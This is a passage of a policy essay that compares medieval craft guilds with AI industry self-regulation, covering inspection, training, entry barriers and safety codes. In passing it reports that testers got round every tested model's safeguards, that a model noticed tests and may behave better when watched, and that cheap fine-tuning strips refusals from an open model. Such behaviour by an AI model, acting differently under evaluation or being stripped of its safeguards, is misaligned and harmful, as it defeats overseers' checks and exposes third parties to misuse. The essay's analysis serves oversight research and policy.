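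Outside testers have found many flaws even with limited access. Britain's AI Security Institute (2025) said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found ways round the safeguards of every system they had tested. But the time they needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The companies' protections were therefore flawed but improving, and the public knows this because outsiders measured them. A seven-hour barrier will stop most amateurs, but perhaps not a determined group.

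The tests are immature. A tester who fails to get a dangerous answer from a model may have asked badly. Some models can also detect that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of the simulated conversations Anthropic ran in September 2025. Unlike cloth under inspection, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a good result may not describe its conduct in ordinary use.

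### Buyers and third parties

These difficulties matter more for AI than they did for cloth, because bad cloth mostly affected its buyers, who could stop buying it. The wardrobe clerk who paid £10.50 for a broadcloth could go to another town the next year if it fell apart. According to a statute Parliament passed to improve Norwich worsteds, foreign buyers turned away from them in the later fifteenth century after finding that the cloth was not as good inside as it looked. Friendly sealers could not protect producers from that loss of trade.

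Towns tended not to let a trade regulate itself when its poor work endangered the neighbours. After the great fire of 1212, London's authorities banned new thatched roofs. A thatcher's customer might have been content with a cheap roof, and inspectors acting honestly for that customer would not have considered the fire risk to the houses next door.

Catastrophic harm from AI, like a fire that spreads from a thatched roof, would fall mostly on people other than the customer. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million and halves the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, from one in a hundred to one in two hundred. The safeguard is worth $50 million to everyone combined. If the developer's customers would suffer 1% of the damage, it is worth only $500,000 to them, and they won't pay $20 million more for the product. The developer might still install it out of conscience,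 or for fear of lawsuits or of its own collapse. But a lawsuit can't recover more than the company owns, and the largest accidents could cost more than that.

Customers also learn from failures, but they need to see a fair number of them. They discovered cheap dye at the first wash, so a town's reputation could adjust within a few seasons. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a developer ten times as safe has a 99% chance. A decade without disaster would barely distinguish the two, and by the time experience did, it would be too late. Near misses such as the October incidents are more informative, if companies look for and report them.

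These points don't apply to everything an AI company sells. A bank can test whether a model gives its clerks wrong answers or leaks their files, and it can change suppliers. The guild evidence transfers fairly well to faults like these, and it suggests that professional buyers often inspect better than producers do. It transfers badly to biological misuse or loss of control. The closest guild parallel to those is the lead in the pewter, which buyers couldn't see at the time of sale. But the lead mostly poisoned the buyer's own household, while biological misuse or loss of control could also harm people who never bought the product.

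The most direct way to get better evidence about inspection is to repeat the hidden-objective experiment on a larger scale, with many planted faults of different kinds. The experiment would compare a company's own testers with outsiders who have the same access and with outsiders who have less. If the company's testers found nearly all of the faults and the outsiders added little, that would support leaving the checking to the producers. If outsiders kept finding serious faults that the company had missed, or had seen and passed, the AI industry would look more like Wildberg.

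The companies could also publish the kinds of figures the Wildberg guild never recorded, such as how many models they tested (including those used only internally), how many crossed a threshold, how often a result delayed a release or changed a model, and who first noticed each incident. A count of incidents means little without these figures, since a company that looks harder will report more. An outsider would have to check them against the company's internal records, as the merchant from Calw did when he took his measure to the sealing counter.

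## Training: whether know-how reaches outsiders

Inspectors have to learn the trade from somebody who already knows it. In his 1998 article, Epstein argued that craft guilds emerged to teach transferable skills, which are worth as much to a rival employer as to the master who taught them. Ogilvie thinks guilds put more effort into excluding people from training than into teaching. Whether outsiders can get this training matters for AI because a few companies hold much of the practical knowledge about making models safe.

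### The master's problem

Suppose teaching a youth costs a master 10 a year for two years in spoiled material and lost time. After that, the youth's work brings in 5 a year more than it costs to keep him. The master has lost 20 after two years and breaks even after six, so the usual seven-year term in London leaves him 5 ahead. If the youth can leave after three years, the master is still 15 short, so he will only teach those who pay him a fee of 15 upfront. A youth whose family can't afford the fee goes untrained, even if the skill would have repaid the cost many times over.

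In Epstein's account, guilds discouraged apprentices from leaving early. They commonly forbade members to hire a runaway apprentice, and a youth who left early could not become a master in that town. A master who could count on six years of service could teach without charging a fee.

The youth needed protection too, especially if he had paid a fee. A master who takes a fee of 15 and spends 10 on the first year's teaching is 5 ahead if the youth then runs away. If he spends another 10 on a second year, he is 5 behind. He therefore gains by teaching for a year and then making life so unbearable that the youth leaves. A guild could punish such a master, but its officers were masters themselves, and Ogilvie says guilds overlooked bad teaching and abuse by their members.

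### What became of the apprentices

Ogilvie reports that 60% of Italian guilds had no training requirement, and that a third to a half of guild apprentices dropped out. The Italian figure is a share of guilds, not of craftsmen. It shows that craftsmen could manage without guild training rules, but they may still have been trained, since members of a guild without a rule may have taken apprentices under private contracts. Ogilvie also compares regions, noting that linen weaving, scythe making and lace making had guilds in much of Germany and Italy but none in many parts of England and Switzerland. Customers also willingly hired women and Jews whom the guilds had refused to train, so those workers must have learned the craft elsewhere.

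Even guilds that required apprenticeship let many people skip it. Ogilvie gives figures for how two eighteenth-century French guilds admitted new masters.

| Guild | By special privilege, often bought | Masters' children without an apprenticeship | After an apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris goldsmiths | A quarter | A third | Less than half |
| Rouen ribbon-makers | A third | Over half | Less than a tenth |

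Many of the masters' children had probably learned at home, so the middle column is not proof of incompetence. But a Thuringian merchant complained in 1681 that the sons of guild weavers "did not know how to do anything", and said he preferred to buy from country weavers outside the guild. Either way, customers couldn't tell from a mastership in these guilds whether its holder had finished an apprenticeship.

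The dropouts are a bigger problem for Epstein's argument. The economic historian Patrick Wallis showed in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2008 that a high proportion of seventeenth-century London apprenticeships ended before the agreed term. Masters kept taking apprentices, and even in the eighteenth century, apprentices outside farming made up between 7.5% and 10% of the English labour force. If masters taught only youths who were bound to stay, there should have been far fewer apprentices.

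Wallis's explanation is that masters were never far out of pocket. A new apprentice fetched, cleaned and minded the shop from the first week, and he learned mostly by watching and trying, which cost the master little. Suppose his chores in the first two years were worth 8 a year. The table shows the master's net gain or loss at different points.

| Arrangement | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 7 years |
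|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, no useful work at first | −20 | −15 | 0 | +5 |
| Fee of 15 at the start | −5 | 0 | +15 | +20 |
| No fee, chores worth 8 a year at first | −4 | +1 | +16 | +21 |

With the chores included, the master is ahead after three years, so he doesn't lose out if the youth leaves then. Many English families also paid a fee. Chris Minns and Wallis later found that in the eighteenth century these fees partly compensated masters for the risk that an apprentice would leave, and that in most trades a family of modest means could pay them. If the arrangement broke down in London, either side could go to the Lord Mayor's Court, a public court that could cancel the contract and order the master to return part of the fee. That reduced the master's temptation to take the money and drive the youth out.

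Some of those who left early had learned enough to earn a living, while others died or went home having learned little, and it is often unclear from the records which. English law also required apprenticeship in many trades from 1563, with or without a guild. The English evidence shows that training could continue despite frequent departures where beginners were useful and a court could settle disputes, but it doesn't prove that guild training was useless. Epstein's argument is stronger for a trade like clockmaking, where a beginner could ruin expensive work for years before becoming useful.

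### How techniques left the family

Training more people improves a craft only if it brings good methods to people who would not otherwise have learned them. The economics paper *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) models this as a question of who learns from whom. In the model, craft knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can pass it on only in person, and each generation learns through apprenticeship to the one before.

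"Clans, Guilds, and Markets" compares four institutions for teaching a craft. In the nuclear family, fathers teach their sons. Fathers care about their sons, so nobody needs to enforce a contract, but methods never pass from one family to another and progress is very slow. In a clan, uncles and cousins teach as well, but they all learned from the same ancestors and have little new to show each other. Guild apprentices can learn from unrelated masters because the guild enforces the bargain on both sides, so techniques improve faster than under clans. Techniques improve fastest in the open market, where courts enforce the bargain and nobody limits the number of apprentices. Guild masters limit the number to keep their own incomes up.

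Apprentices benefit from unrelated teachers because they have more methods to choose from. Suppose each family's method for some task saves between 0 and 100 hours a year, with every value equally likely. An apprentice who learns from three unrelated masters and keeps the best method will save 75 hours on average. If he learns from three uncles who all had the same teacher, he will save 50 on average, because they all teach the same method.

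De la Croix and his co-authors use the model to explain why western Europe pulled ahead of regions where clans controlled training. The model leaves out every way of learning except apprenticeship, as they acknowledge in a summary that Naked Capitalism reprinted as *Apprenticeship and the Rise of Europe*, so a craftsman can't learn from a book or a rival's product. It also assumes that guilds enforced training contracts and let methods pass between unrelated masters, which Ogilvie disputes. The model can therefore show what guilds would have contributed if Epstein was right about them, but it can't test whether he was right.

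Ogilvie's evidence on this point varies in quality. She finds that guild assemblies mostly discussed how to defend the guild's privileges, and that they talked about opposing new technology more often than adopting it. This is direct evidence, although masters could have traded techniques informally without leaving any record. She also argues that compulsory travel for journeymen did little to spread techniques. Guilds required it in Germany and Austria, which stagnated, but not in Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Republic or eighteenth-century England, where innovations spread quickly. But these places differed in many other ways. Her best point is that craftsmen moved about anyway. Europe had around 300,000 migrant workers in about 1750, and only a minority were guild journeymen.

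Ogilvie and the three economists agree that open training backed by courts beats guild training, but they disagree about what would have replaced the guilds. Guilds look good if the alternative was the clan, but unnecessary if it was a private contract that a town court would enforce. The AI industry already has courts, universities, journals and the internet, so a closed group of companies has to do better than open publication to justify itself.

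### What AI companies publish and what they keep

AI companies train their staff without anything like a guild to make them do it. Californian courts have long refused to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and researchers move freely between the labs. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Labs still hire and train people who may leave within two years, presumably because new staff are useful almost at once, as the apprentices Wallis studied were. Researchers who change jobs carry safety methods from lab to lab, but companies that can't match the leading labs' salaries benefit less.

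The Frontier Model Forum publishes a good deal that anyone can read. The first in its series of technical reports on safety frameworks covered testing for dangerous capabilities. That report drew mainly on the practices of the Forum's own members and did not cover how to judge whether safeguards work. When it started the series, the Forum planned further reports on thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, and it invited researchers and organisations beyond its membership to help refine the methods. It has since published reports on outside assessment and cyber risks, along with shorter papers on security.

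The members share other information only with each other. In March 2025 they all signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as "restricted to FMF member firms". These are weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); threats, including who is trying to steal or manipulate a model and how; and worrying capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting without supervision. Sharing is voluntary and confidential, on terms meant to protect intellectual property and keep the companies within competition law.

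The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and computer security questions that could serve either research or an attack. The Forum planned a trial of sharing with other frontier AI companies and hoped to pass on some tools that were too dangerous to publish. In June, the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that the companies still needed clear guidance on what competition and export-control law allowed them to share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

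Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public library of working jailbreaks would help attackers as much as defenders. Guild masters with a secret dye recipe never faced this problem. But the justification applies only to material an attacker could use, and it supports choosing recipients carefully rather than sharing only with members. An improved procedure for reviewing a model before release would probably give an attacker very little, and a non-member that agreed to the same confidentiality could hold a jailbreak collection as safely as a member.

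To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or widely deploy frontier models, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also publish guidelines for managing their risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, support outside safety research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A company could therefore trail the leaders by nearly twelve months and still meet the capability rule. In June 2026 the Forum still had only six members, and their representatives sat on its board.

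The safety conditions are sensible, since sending a collection of attacks to a company with no review process is risky. The capability condition is harder to defend as a rule about safety know-how, because small developers usually have the fewest safety staff and so the most to learn. They also face many of the same attacks as large developers, because a jailbreak written for one model often works on others. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) demonstrated this by using open models to find strings of text that also got past the safeguards of several companies' chatbots.

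Meserole raised a related danger, which he called adversarial distillation. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, against the owner's terms, and so copy much of its ability without its safeguards. This is an argument for publishing more safety methods, since outsiders can gain capability without the leading labs' consent but get safety methods only if somebody sends or publishes them. A developer that secretly copies a rival's model may not want the safeguards, but an honest one with a small budget probably would.

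The Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-backed group, proposed its own channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, in August, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) put the Alliance's membership at twenty times the Forum's. A group that large will find it harder to keep secrets, so members may withhold their most sensitive findings, but it could spread ordinary good practice much further.

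### Who would qualify as an auditor

Auditing is the skill the industry will need most. Google's plan for a federal body would require yearly audits, and the White House Accord also covers audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). SAFA plans to set qualifications for both auditing organisations and their staff, 李 reports. The companies have not published any criteria.

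Epstein's problem does arise here. Suppose a non-profit testing group spends two years teaching someone to find hidden faults in models, and a lab hires her a year later at several times the salary. In the example's terms, the group is 15 short. It can't charge trainees that much, and nobody would want it to bind them for six years. But the labs benefit from her training whether they hire her or have her audit them, so they could pay the 15. A SAFA that spent part of its members' dues on training auditors would do what Epstein thought guilds did, without needing to hold anyone to a contract.

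Certification can also help build the profession. A credential that every lab accepts gives students a reason to spend a year learning the work and gives universities a reason to teach it. The credential also lets a little-known new firm compete with METR, because clients no longer have to judge the firm's skill for themselves.

The same certificate limits the supply of audits if companies can't hire auditors without it. Suppose the industry needs 40 audits a year and each takes a team three months. Ten teams could do them all. If only five are certified, either half the audits are delayed or each must be done in half the time. The certified teams could raise their prices, and they would have little reason to want a sixth team certified.

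In a similar case, U.S. states raised the education required for a public accountant's licence from the usual four years of college to about five, a change that the accountants' own professional association had promoted. States did so at different times, which let John Barrios compare them in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022). The rule reduced the number of people entering the profession and kept out strong candidates as well as weak ones. Barrios found no difference in quality between accountants who qualified under the new rule and the rest. He measured quality indirectly, using evidence such as careers and writing, so the rule might have improved audits in ways he couldn't see.

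Requiring AI auditors to have audited, say, three frontier models sounds reasonable, but it would be the most worrying criterion. Only people the labs had already admitted could meet it, because an auditor can't practise on a frontier model without the developer's help. In its report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that developers may choose when and how deeply to involve assessors, depending partly on "assessor qualifications". If the same companies also set the qualifications, they would control both the credential and the experience needed to earn it, much as guild masters did when only they could train apprentices and judge their masterpieces.

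Some limit on the number of auditors is unavoidable. *Frontier AI auditing* calls for auditors to have deep access to information that companies don't publish, and someone has to check that they won't leak or sell it. But applicants don't need experience to pass a background check, and a government agency could do the checking.

An exam could replace most of the experience requirement. An examiner could prepare many models like the one in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, each with different faults, and certify any team that finds enough of the faults. The examiner would have to change the faults regularly, because candidates would soon share the answers, and would probably have to borrow a model from a lab to make the exam realistic. But the exam would test the skill that clients want, and a team nobody had heard of could take it. Once some teams had qualified, the examiner could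 check whether the certificate reflects skill by giving the same models to uncertified teams and seeing whether they find fewer faults.

Researchers can also check whether the labs' safety know-how reaches outsiders. Six of the twelve companies in METR's comparison of safety frameworks (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) do not belong to the Forum, so the idea of a framework has spread beyond its members. But several of them had promised governments that they would publish one, and a framework is much easier to copy than a working test. Researchers could get better evidence by tracing particular methods. They could take procedures that first appeared in a Forum report and look for them in the safety documents that non-members publish over the next two years. They could then ask members, in confidence, when they began using methods that they had shared only with each other, and find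 out when outsiders started using them. If non-members quickly adopt what the Forum publishes but lag years behind on the rest, keeping methods private is holding safety back. If they ignore even the published methods, they lack staff or interest, and publishing the rest would change little.

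## Entry: whom the rules keep out

A craftsman who had learned his trade still needed a guild's permission to practise it. Most historians accept that guilds wanted to restrict admission, but they disagree about how many people the restrictions stopped, partly because one side has studied the rules and the other has studied the people who got past them. People could easily end up disagreeing about AI standards for the same reason.

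### What guilds demanded

According to Ogilvie, joining a guild cost more than a year's income on average, and some Parisian guilds charged far more. In the sixteenth century, the grocers charged a journeyman about nine years' wages. In the eighteenth, the furriers charged slightly more than that even to a master's son, who paid their lowest fee.

In some trades money was not enough, because the guild capped the number of masters. Seventeenth-century Paris had half a million inhabitants but allowed at most 20 master metal-engravers and 72 master clockmakers. Many towns also required masters to be citizens, and citizenship was expensive. In most English and Dutch towns, 30% to 50% of people were citizens, compared with only 5% to 10% in medieval Venice.

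Other rules excluded people regardless of what they could pay. Ogilvie found 55 all-female guilds and 343 mixed ones in Europe between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries, compared with tens of thousands of male ones. Most guilds let a master's widow carry on the workshop, but often only if she stayed unmarried, had a son or paid extra. Widows headed 18% of town households but only 8% of guild workshops. Virtually all guilds excluded Jews. Some German guilds required proof that all eight of an applicant's great-grandparents were of legitimate birth, and some Spanish ones rejected boys for having dark skin.

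De Vries counts 4,919 entries on barriers to entry in Ogilvie's collection. Many of them are rules, and a rule against outsiders is good evidence of what the masters wanted but weaker evidence of who ended up in the workshops.

### Who became a master

*Access to the Trade* (Prak, Crowston and colleagues, 2020) uses guild membership registers instead. The records cover more than 100,000 masters in 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21, from Bristol to Vienna and from Gdansk to Madrid, mostly between 1600 and 1800. The study counts a man as an outsider if his parents did not belong to the guild or, on a separate measure, if he came from another town.

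Outsiders were common by both measures, though their share varied widely among guilds. In 40% of the guilds, members' children made up fewer than one in five new masters, and in one guild in seven they made up half or more. In 61% of the guilds, fewer than half of the new masters were local.

| Place | Members' children among new masters |
|---|---|
| Wildberg weavers | Over 90% |
| Valencia silk guild, 1750–1799 | 66% |
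| Rouen | 57% |
| 's-Hertogenbosch | 40% |
| Eight German guilds, leaving out Wildberg | 36% on average |
| Low Countries | 27% on average |
| France | 26% on average |
| England | Rarely above 20% |

These figures leave out men who entered a guild through marriage. In Hildesheim, a small German town, about 60% of new masters in four guilds had married a master's daughter or widow, and members' sons took most of the remaining places. But marriage gave no right to join most English or Dutch guilds.

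A high share of locals in a guild could also mean that few strangers had moved to the town, so Prak and colleagues compared some guilds with the population around them. In early seventeenth-century London, 28% of new masters and 23% of women came from the city, which suggests that the guilds were about as open as the city was. Dutch guilds differed more. Locals made up 23% of Amsterdam's tailors but 47% of its population, and 77% of Rotterdam's goldsmiths but 45% of its population.

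Prak and colleagues concluded that many guilds were open to such a wide range of people that the word "monopoly" explains little about them. Any extra income would have spread thinly over a large and changing membership. They made an exception for guilds with strict quotas.

### How both accounts can be right

Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different towns. Prak and colleagues tested four explanations for why some guilds were more open than others, and only town size held up well. Large towns needed immigrants to maintain their population, and they had too many suburbs and back streets for guild officers to watch. Wildberg, the centre of Ogilvie's earlier research, had fewer than 2,000 people. Since there were many small towns, it's possible that most guilds were fairly closed while most masters belonged to open ones.

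The two sides also count different people. A study of where guilds' male masters came from gives a guild no lower openness score for the women and Jews whom every guild refused. Prak and colleagues acknowledge this. They left women out of their measure because nearly all guilds excluded them, so counting them would not have distinguished one guild from another. For a historian asking how much talent the guilds wasted, the exclusion of women is the largest loss.

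The origin of new masters also does not show how many places there were. Suppose a cap of 20 masters keeps prices high enough for each to earn 30 a year more than he could as a journeyman, or 600 over a 20-year working life. The guild could sell a vacant place to an outsider for 500. He would end up 100 better off, the sitting masters would share the 500, and customers would pay for both gains through higher prices. The register would show that the guild recruited outsiders, but the rent would be no smaller.

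Finally, registers list only people who got in. They omit anyone who knew he couldn't afford the fee and became a labourer instead. Ogilvie's best evidence about such people comes from what happened when entry became easier. Some Dutch towns forced their guilds to lower entry costs in the 1750s, and poorer newcomers, especially women, joined in large numbers. After France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of people applied to practise trades that had been closed to them. Some had probably already been working illegally, but even they had lacked the right to advertise or to sue a customer.

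The butchers' guild of 's-Hertogenbosch illustrates most of this. The town's meat hall had a fixed number of stalls, the butchers owned them, and in the later eighteenth century every new member was the son or son-in-law of another member. The guild enrolled some of them as toddlers. In 1770 the commander of the garrison complained that his soldiers were paying too much, so the authorities let in outside suppliers. Several butchers moved to the town, eight of them Jewish, and sold meat for less. Three years later the guild protested that the newcomers' meat was cheap only because it was bad. The authorities restored the guild's privileges on condition that it kept prices down.

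The guild's complaint may have been justified, since bad meat can kill people. But the guild would have made the same complaint about good meat, and the authorities had no better evidence than the word of the sellers who had lost business.

### When compliance costs too much for a small firm

A safety rule can keep a company out of a market in two ways. A cost barrier is a fixed expense, such as an audit, that a small firm cannot spread over enough sales. A design barrier is a requirement that one type of product cannot meet at any price. The best measurements of cost barriers in the digital economy come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

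In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside services, such as advertising and analytics tools, that about 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the average site had cut its use of these services by 15%. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. By the end of 2018, the number of services per site had returned to its earlier level.

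*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, covers 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by half. Other changes in Google's store may account for part of the drop. The paper does not estimate the value of the privacy that users gained, so it cannot determine whether the law was worthwhile overall.

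The EU's institutions, not industry, wrote the GDPR, and large technology companies opposed much of it. Concentration can therefore rise without leading companies planning it, and a rise after an AI standard appears would not prove that the companies that wrote it intended one. In the website study, many of the sites that dropped a small supplier had no proof that it was breaking the law, but they were responsible for what it did with visitors' data and preferred a company they knew. A bank choosing between a model with a SAFA assessment and one without might reason in the same way.

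The laws on frontier AI have tried to avoid the problem by exempting small developers. Each law measures a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Law | Training threshold (operations) | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, basic duties | Over 10²⁶ | None |
| California's SB 53, full duties | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in the previous year |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in the previous year |
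| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | About 10²³, as a guide | None |
| EU AI Act, models presumed to pose systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ | None |

New York's legislature passed a bill that defined large developers by how much they spent on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that aligned its definitions with California's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the clearest candidates for the full duties in both states. Cohere, whose chief executive has complained loudest about barriers, reported about $240 million in annualised revenue for 2025, less than half the revenue threshold for those duties.

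The European threshold covers more companies. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, when only a handful were above 10²⁶. Mistral, a French company much smaller than the American leaders, makes one of them, Large 2, which Epoch AI estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵. Because the European rules have no revenue test, a company like Mistral has the same duties as Google, although the Code of Practice lets small and medium-sized companies comply more simply.

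The cost of compliance is poorly known. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of new regulation, made one of the few estimates in 2025 by asking several language models to read an early draft of the RAISE Act as a compliance officer would. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 a year after that. The method is crude, and the law has changed since. The cost of training can be roughly calculated from chip rental prices. The H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million.

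| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| First year's compliance work, at $300 an hour | $0.3 million to $0.8 million |
| Each later year | $0.1 million to $0.5 million |
| One training run of 10²⁶ operations | $140 million |

Even at ten times the highest estimate, compliance would cost about 6% as much as the training run and less than 2% of the revenue at which the full duties begin. Newer chips make the run cheaper, but the training figure leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts, which can cost more than the final run.

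The cost argument is weak against current laws but stronger against what might come next. Rinehart's estimate covers mostly paperwork, while Google's and Hassabis's plans add yearly audits and testing before release. Testing also takes time. If a model earns most of its income in the six months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that period. The loss is proportional to sales, so in theory it hits a large company as hard as a small one. But a challenger with a single product and a few months' cash may not survive a delay that Google would.

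Thresholds also go out of date. If the cost of computing falls by about a quarter each year, the $140 million run will cost roughly $33 million after five years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. The revenue test would still protect the smaller ones in California and New York, but in Europe their only protection would be the European Commission's power to raise the threshold. Some capable models already fall below the thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled the best American chatbots of late 2024 on many tests, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the European threshold for systemic risk. Leaving such a model out helps competition but harms safety if the model is dangerous.

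California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Companies just above or below a threshold will know exactly how much they would gain or lose from a change. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect policy across the United States and abroad.

### Two cases about safety codes

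Design barriers can be harder to spot because a requirement may look like ordinary engineering. Two American companies have taken such disputes over safety codes to the Supreme Court and won.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had written into law. One paragraph of the code required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

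John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met its chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. They drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's secretary passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, as was normal, so Hardin answered a letter he had helped draft. His reply, on ASME stationery, warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay.

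McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. Hydrolevel found out the next year and complained to ASME, which replied that the code did not forbid a delay so long as the fuel went off in time, but buyers stayed wary. Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller's owner and Hardin's employer settled, while ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, because the two men had acted with the authority ASME appeared to have given them. The majority thought that a society with so much power over other people's businesses should have a reason to keep its volunteers honest.

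*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned conduit, the pipes that protect electrical wiring inside buildings. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt almost unchanged. Insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories tend to insist on it. The code approved steel conduit. Indian Head made plastic conduit, which was easier to bend and less likely to cause a short circuit, and asked the Association to approve it too. Opponents said it could give off poisonous fumes in a fire.

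An expert panel backed the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the Association's annual meeting in 1980. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, met with other steel interests and agreed to block it. Together they signed up 230 new members to attend and vote. Allied recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, the agents' employees, workers from two divisions that sold nothing electrical and the wife of a national sales director. The group spent over $100,000 on memberships and travel. At the meeting, its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. Few of the recruits had the documents they needed to follow the discussion. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

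Indian Head appealed to the Association's board, which found that the steel group had got round the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. Allied argued that it had merely been lobbying, since governments adopted the code, and American law protects people who petition the government. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the Association was a private body full of competitors and the damages covered only sales that Indian Head lost because the market followed the code, excluding any effect of its adoption into law.

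The fumes were a real concern, and when the code admitted Indian Head's type of conduit in 1984, it allowed the conduit only in buildings of up to three storeys. A fair process might have reached that compromise in 1980. The Court did not condemn private safety standards in general, and said that they can help competition when experts judge the merits and the procedures keep members with a stake in the outcome from biasing it.

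A developer outside SAFA, which has three founders and no settled terms of membership, has no vote, so SAFA's planners have little need to pack a meeting. Indian Head at least belonged to an association that any outsider could join, and it came within five votes of winning. Hydrolevel's experience is the closer parallel, because so much in AI testing depends on interpretation. Somebody will have to decide whether a new safeguard is equivalent to the usual one, or whether a small change makes a released model a new model that needs testing again. If that person works for a leading lab and the question concerns a competitor, they could rule against the competitor without changing the written standard.

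The remedy was also slow. Hydrolevel waited eleven years from the letter to the Supreme Court's decision, and Indian Head waited eight from the vote. An AI developer that wins a similar case in 2035 will have missed the market for several generations of models. Rules that bar anyone from deciding how a standard applies to a rival, and an appeal to outsiders that takes weeks, would help it more than the right to triple damages.

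### Models that nobody can switch off

For AI, the design barrier most likely to matter is a requirement to monitor how people use a model or to withdraw it after an accident. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to the model, but the developer of an open-weight model could not have complied.

The wording of a rule can decide whether open-weight models remain lawful. Senator Wiener's first frontier AI bill in California required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. Open-weight developers objected that no one could shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty covered only models under the developer's control. This removed the barrier, but also any protection the duty offered against misuse of those copies. His later law, SB 53, has no shutdown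 duty. The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some of its paperwork unless it classes them as posing systemic risk.

Such rules reflect a real difference in risk. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed in 2023 that someone with one graphics processor and less than $200 could retrain Meta's Llama 2 chat model until it almost never refused a harmful request. Safeguards on a hosted model fail too, but its owner can notice the attack and repair them.

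Whether that difference justifies a monitoring rule depends on what the model can do without its safeguards and what people can already download. Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with a weapon. A monitored service stops 990 of them, while an open-weight model stops nobody. If the model is dangerous, one in a hundred of those who get through receives the help they needed.

| The model with its safeguards removed | Successes if only a monitored service exists | Successes if the developer publishes the weights | Successes a monitoring rule prevents |
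|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no real help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives dangerous help, and no similar model is public | 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Gives dangerous help, but a similar model is already public | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, the rule excludes a harmless product, much as the steel makers excluded plastic conduit from low buildings. In the second, it does what a safety rule should, even if it may also suit competitors with closed models. The third row is the usual defence of open-weight releases. It is right about any single model, but applied repeatedly it would permit a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

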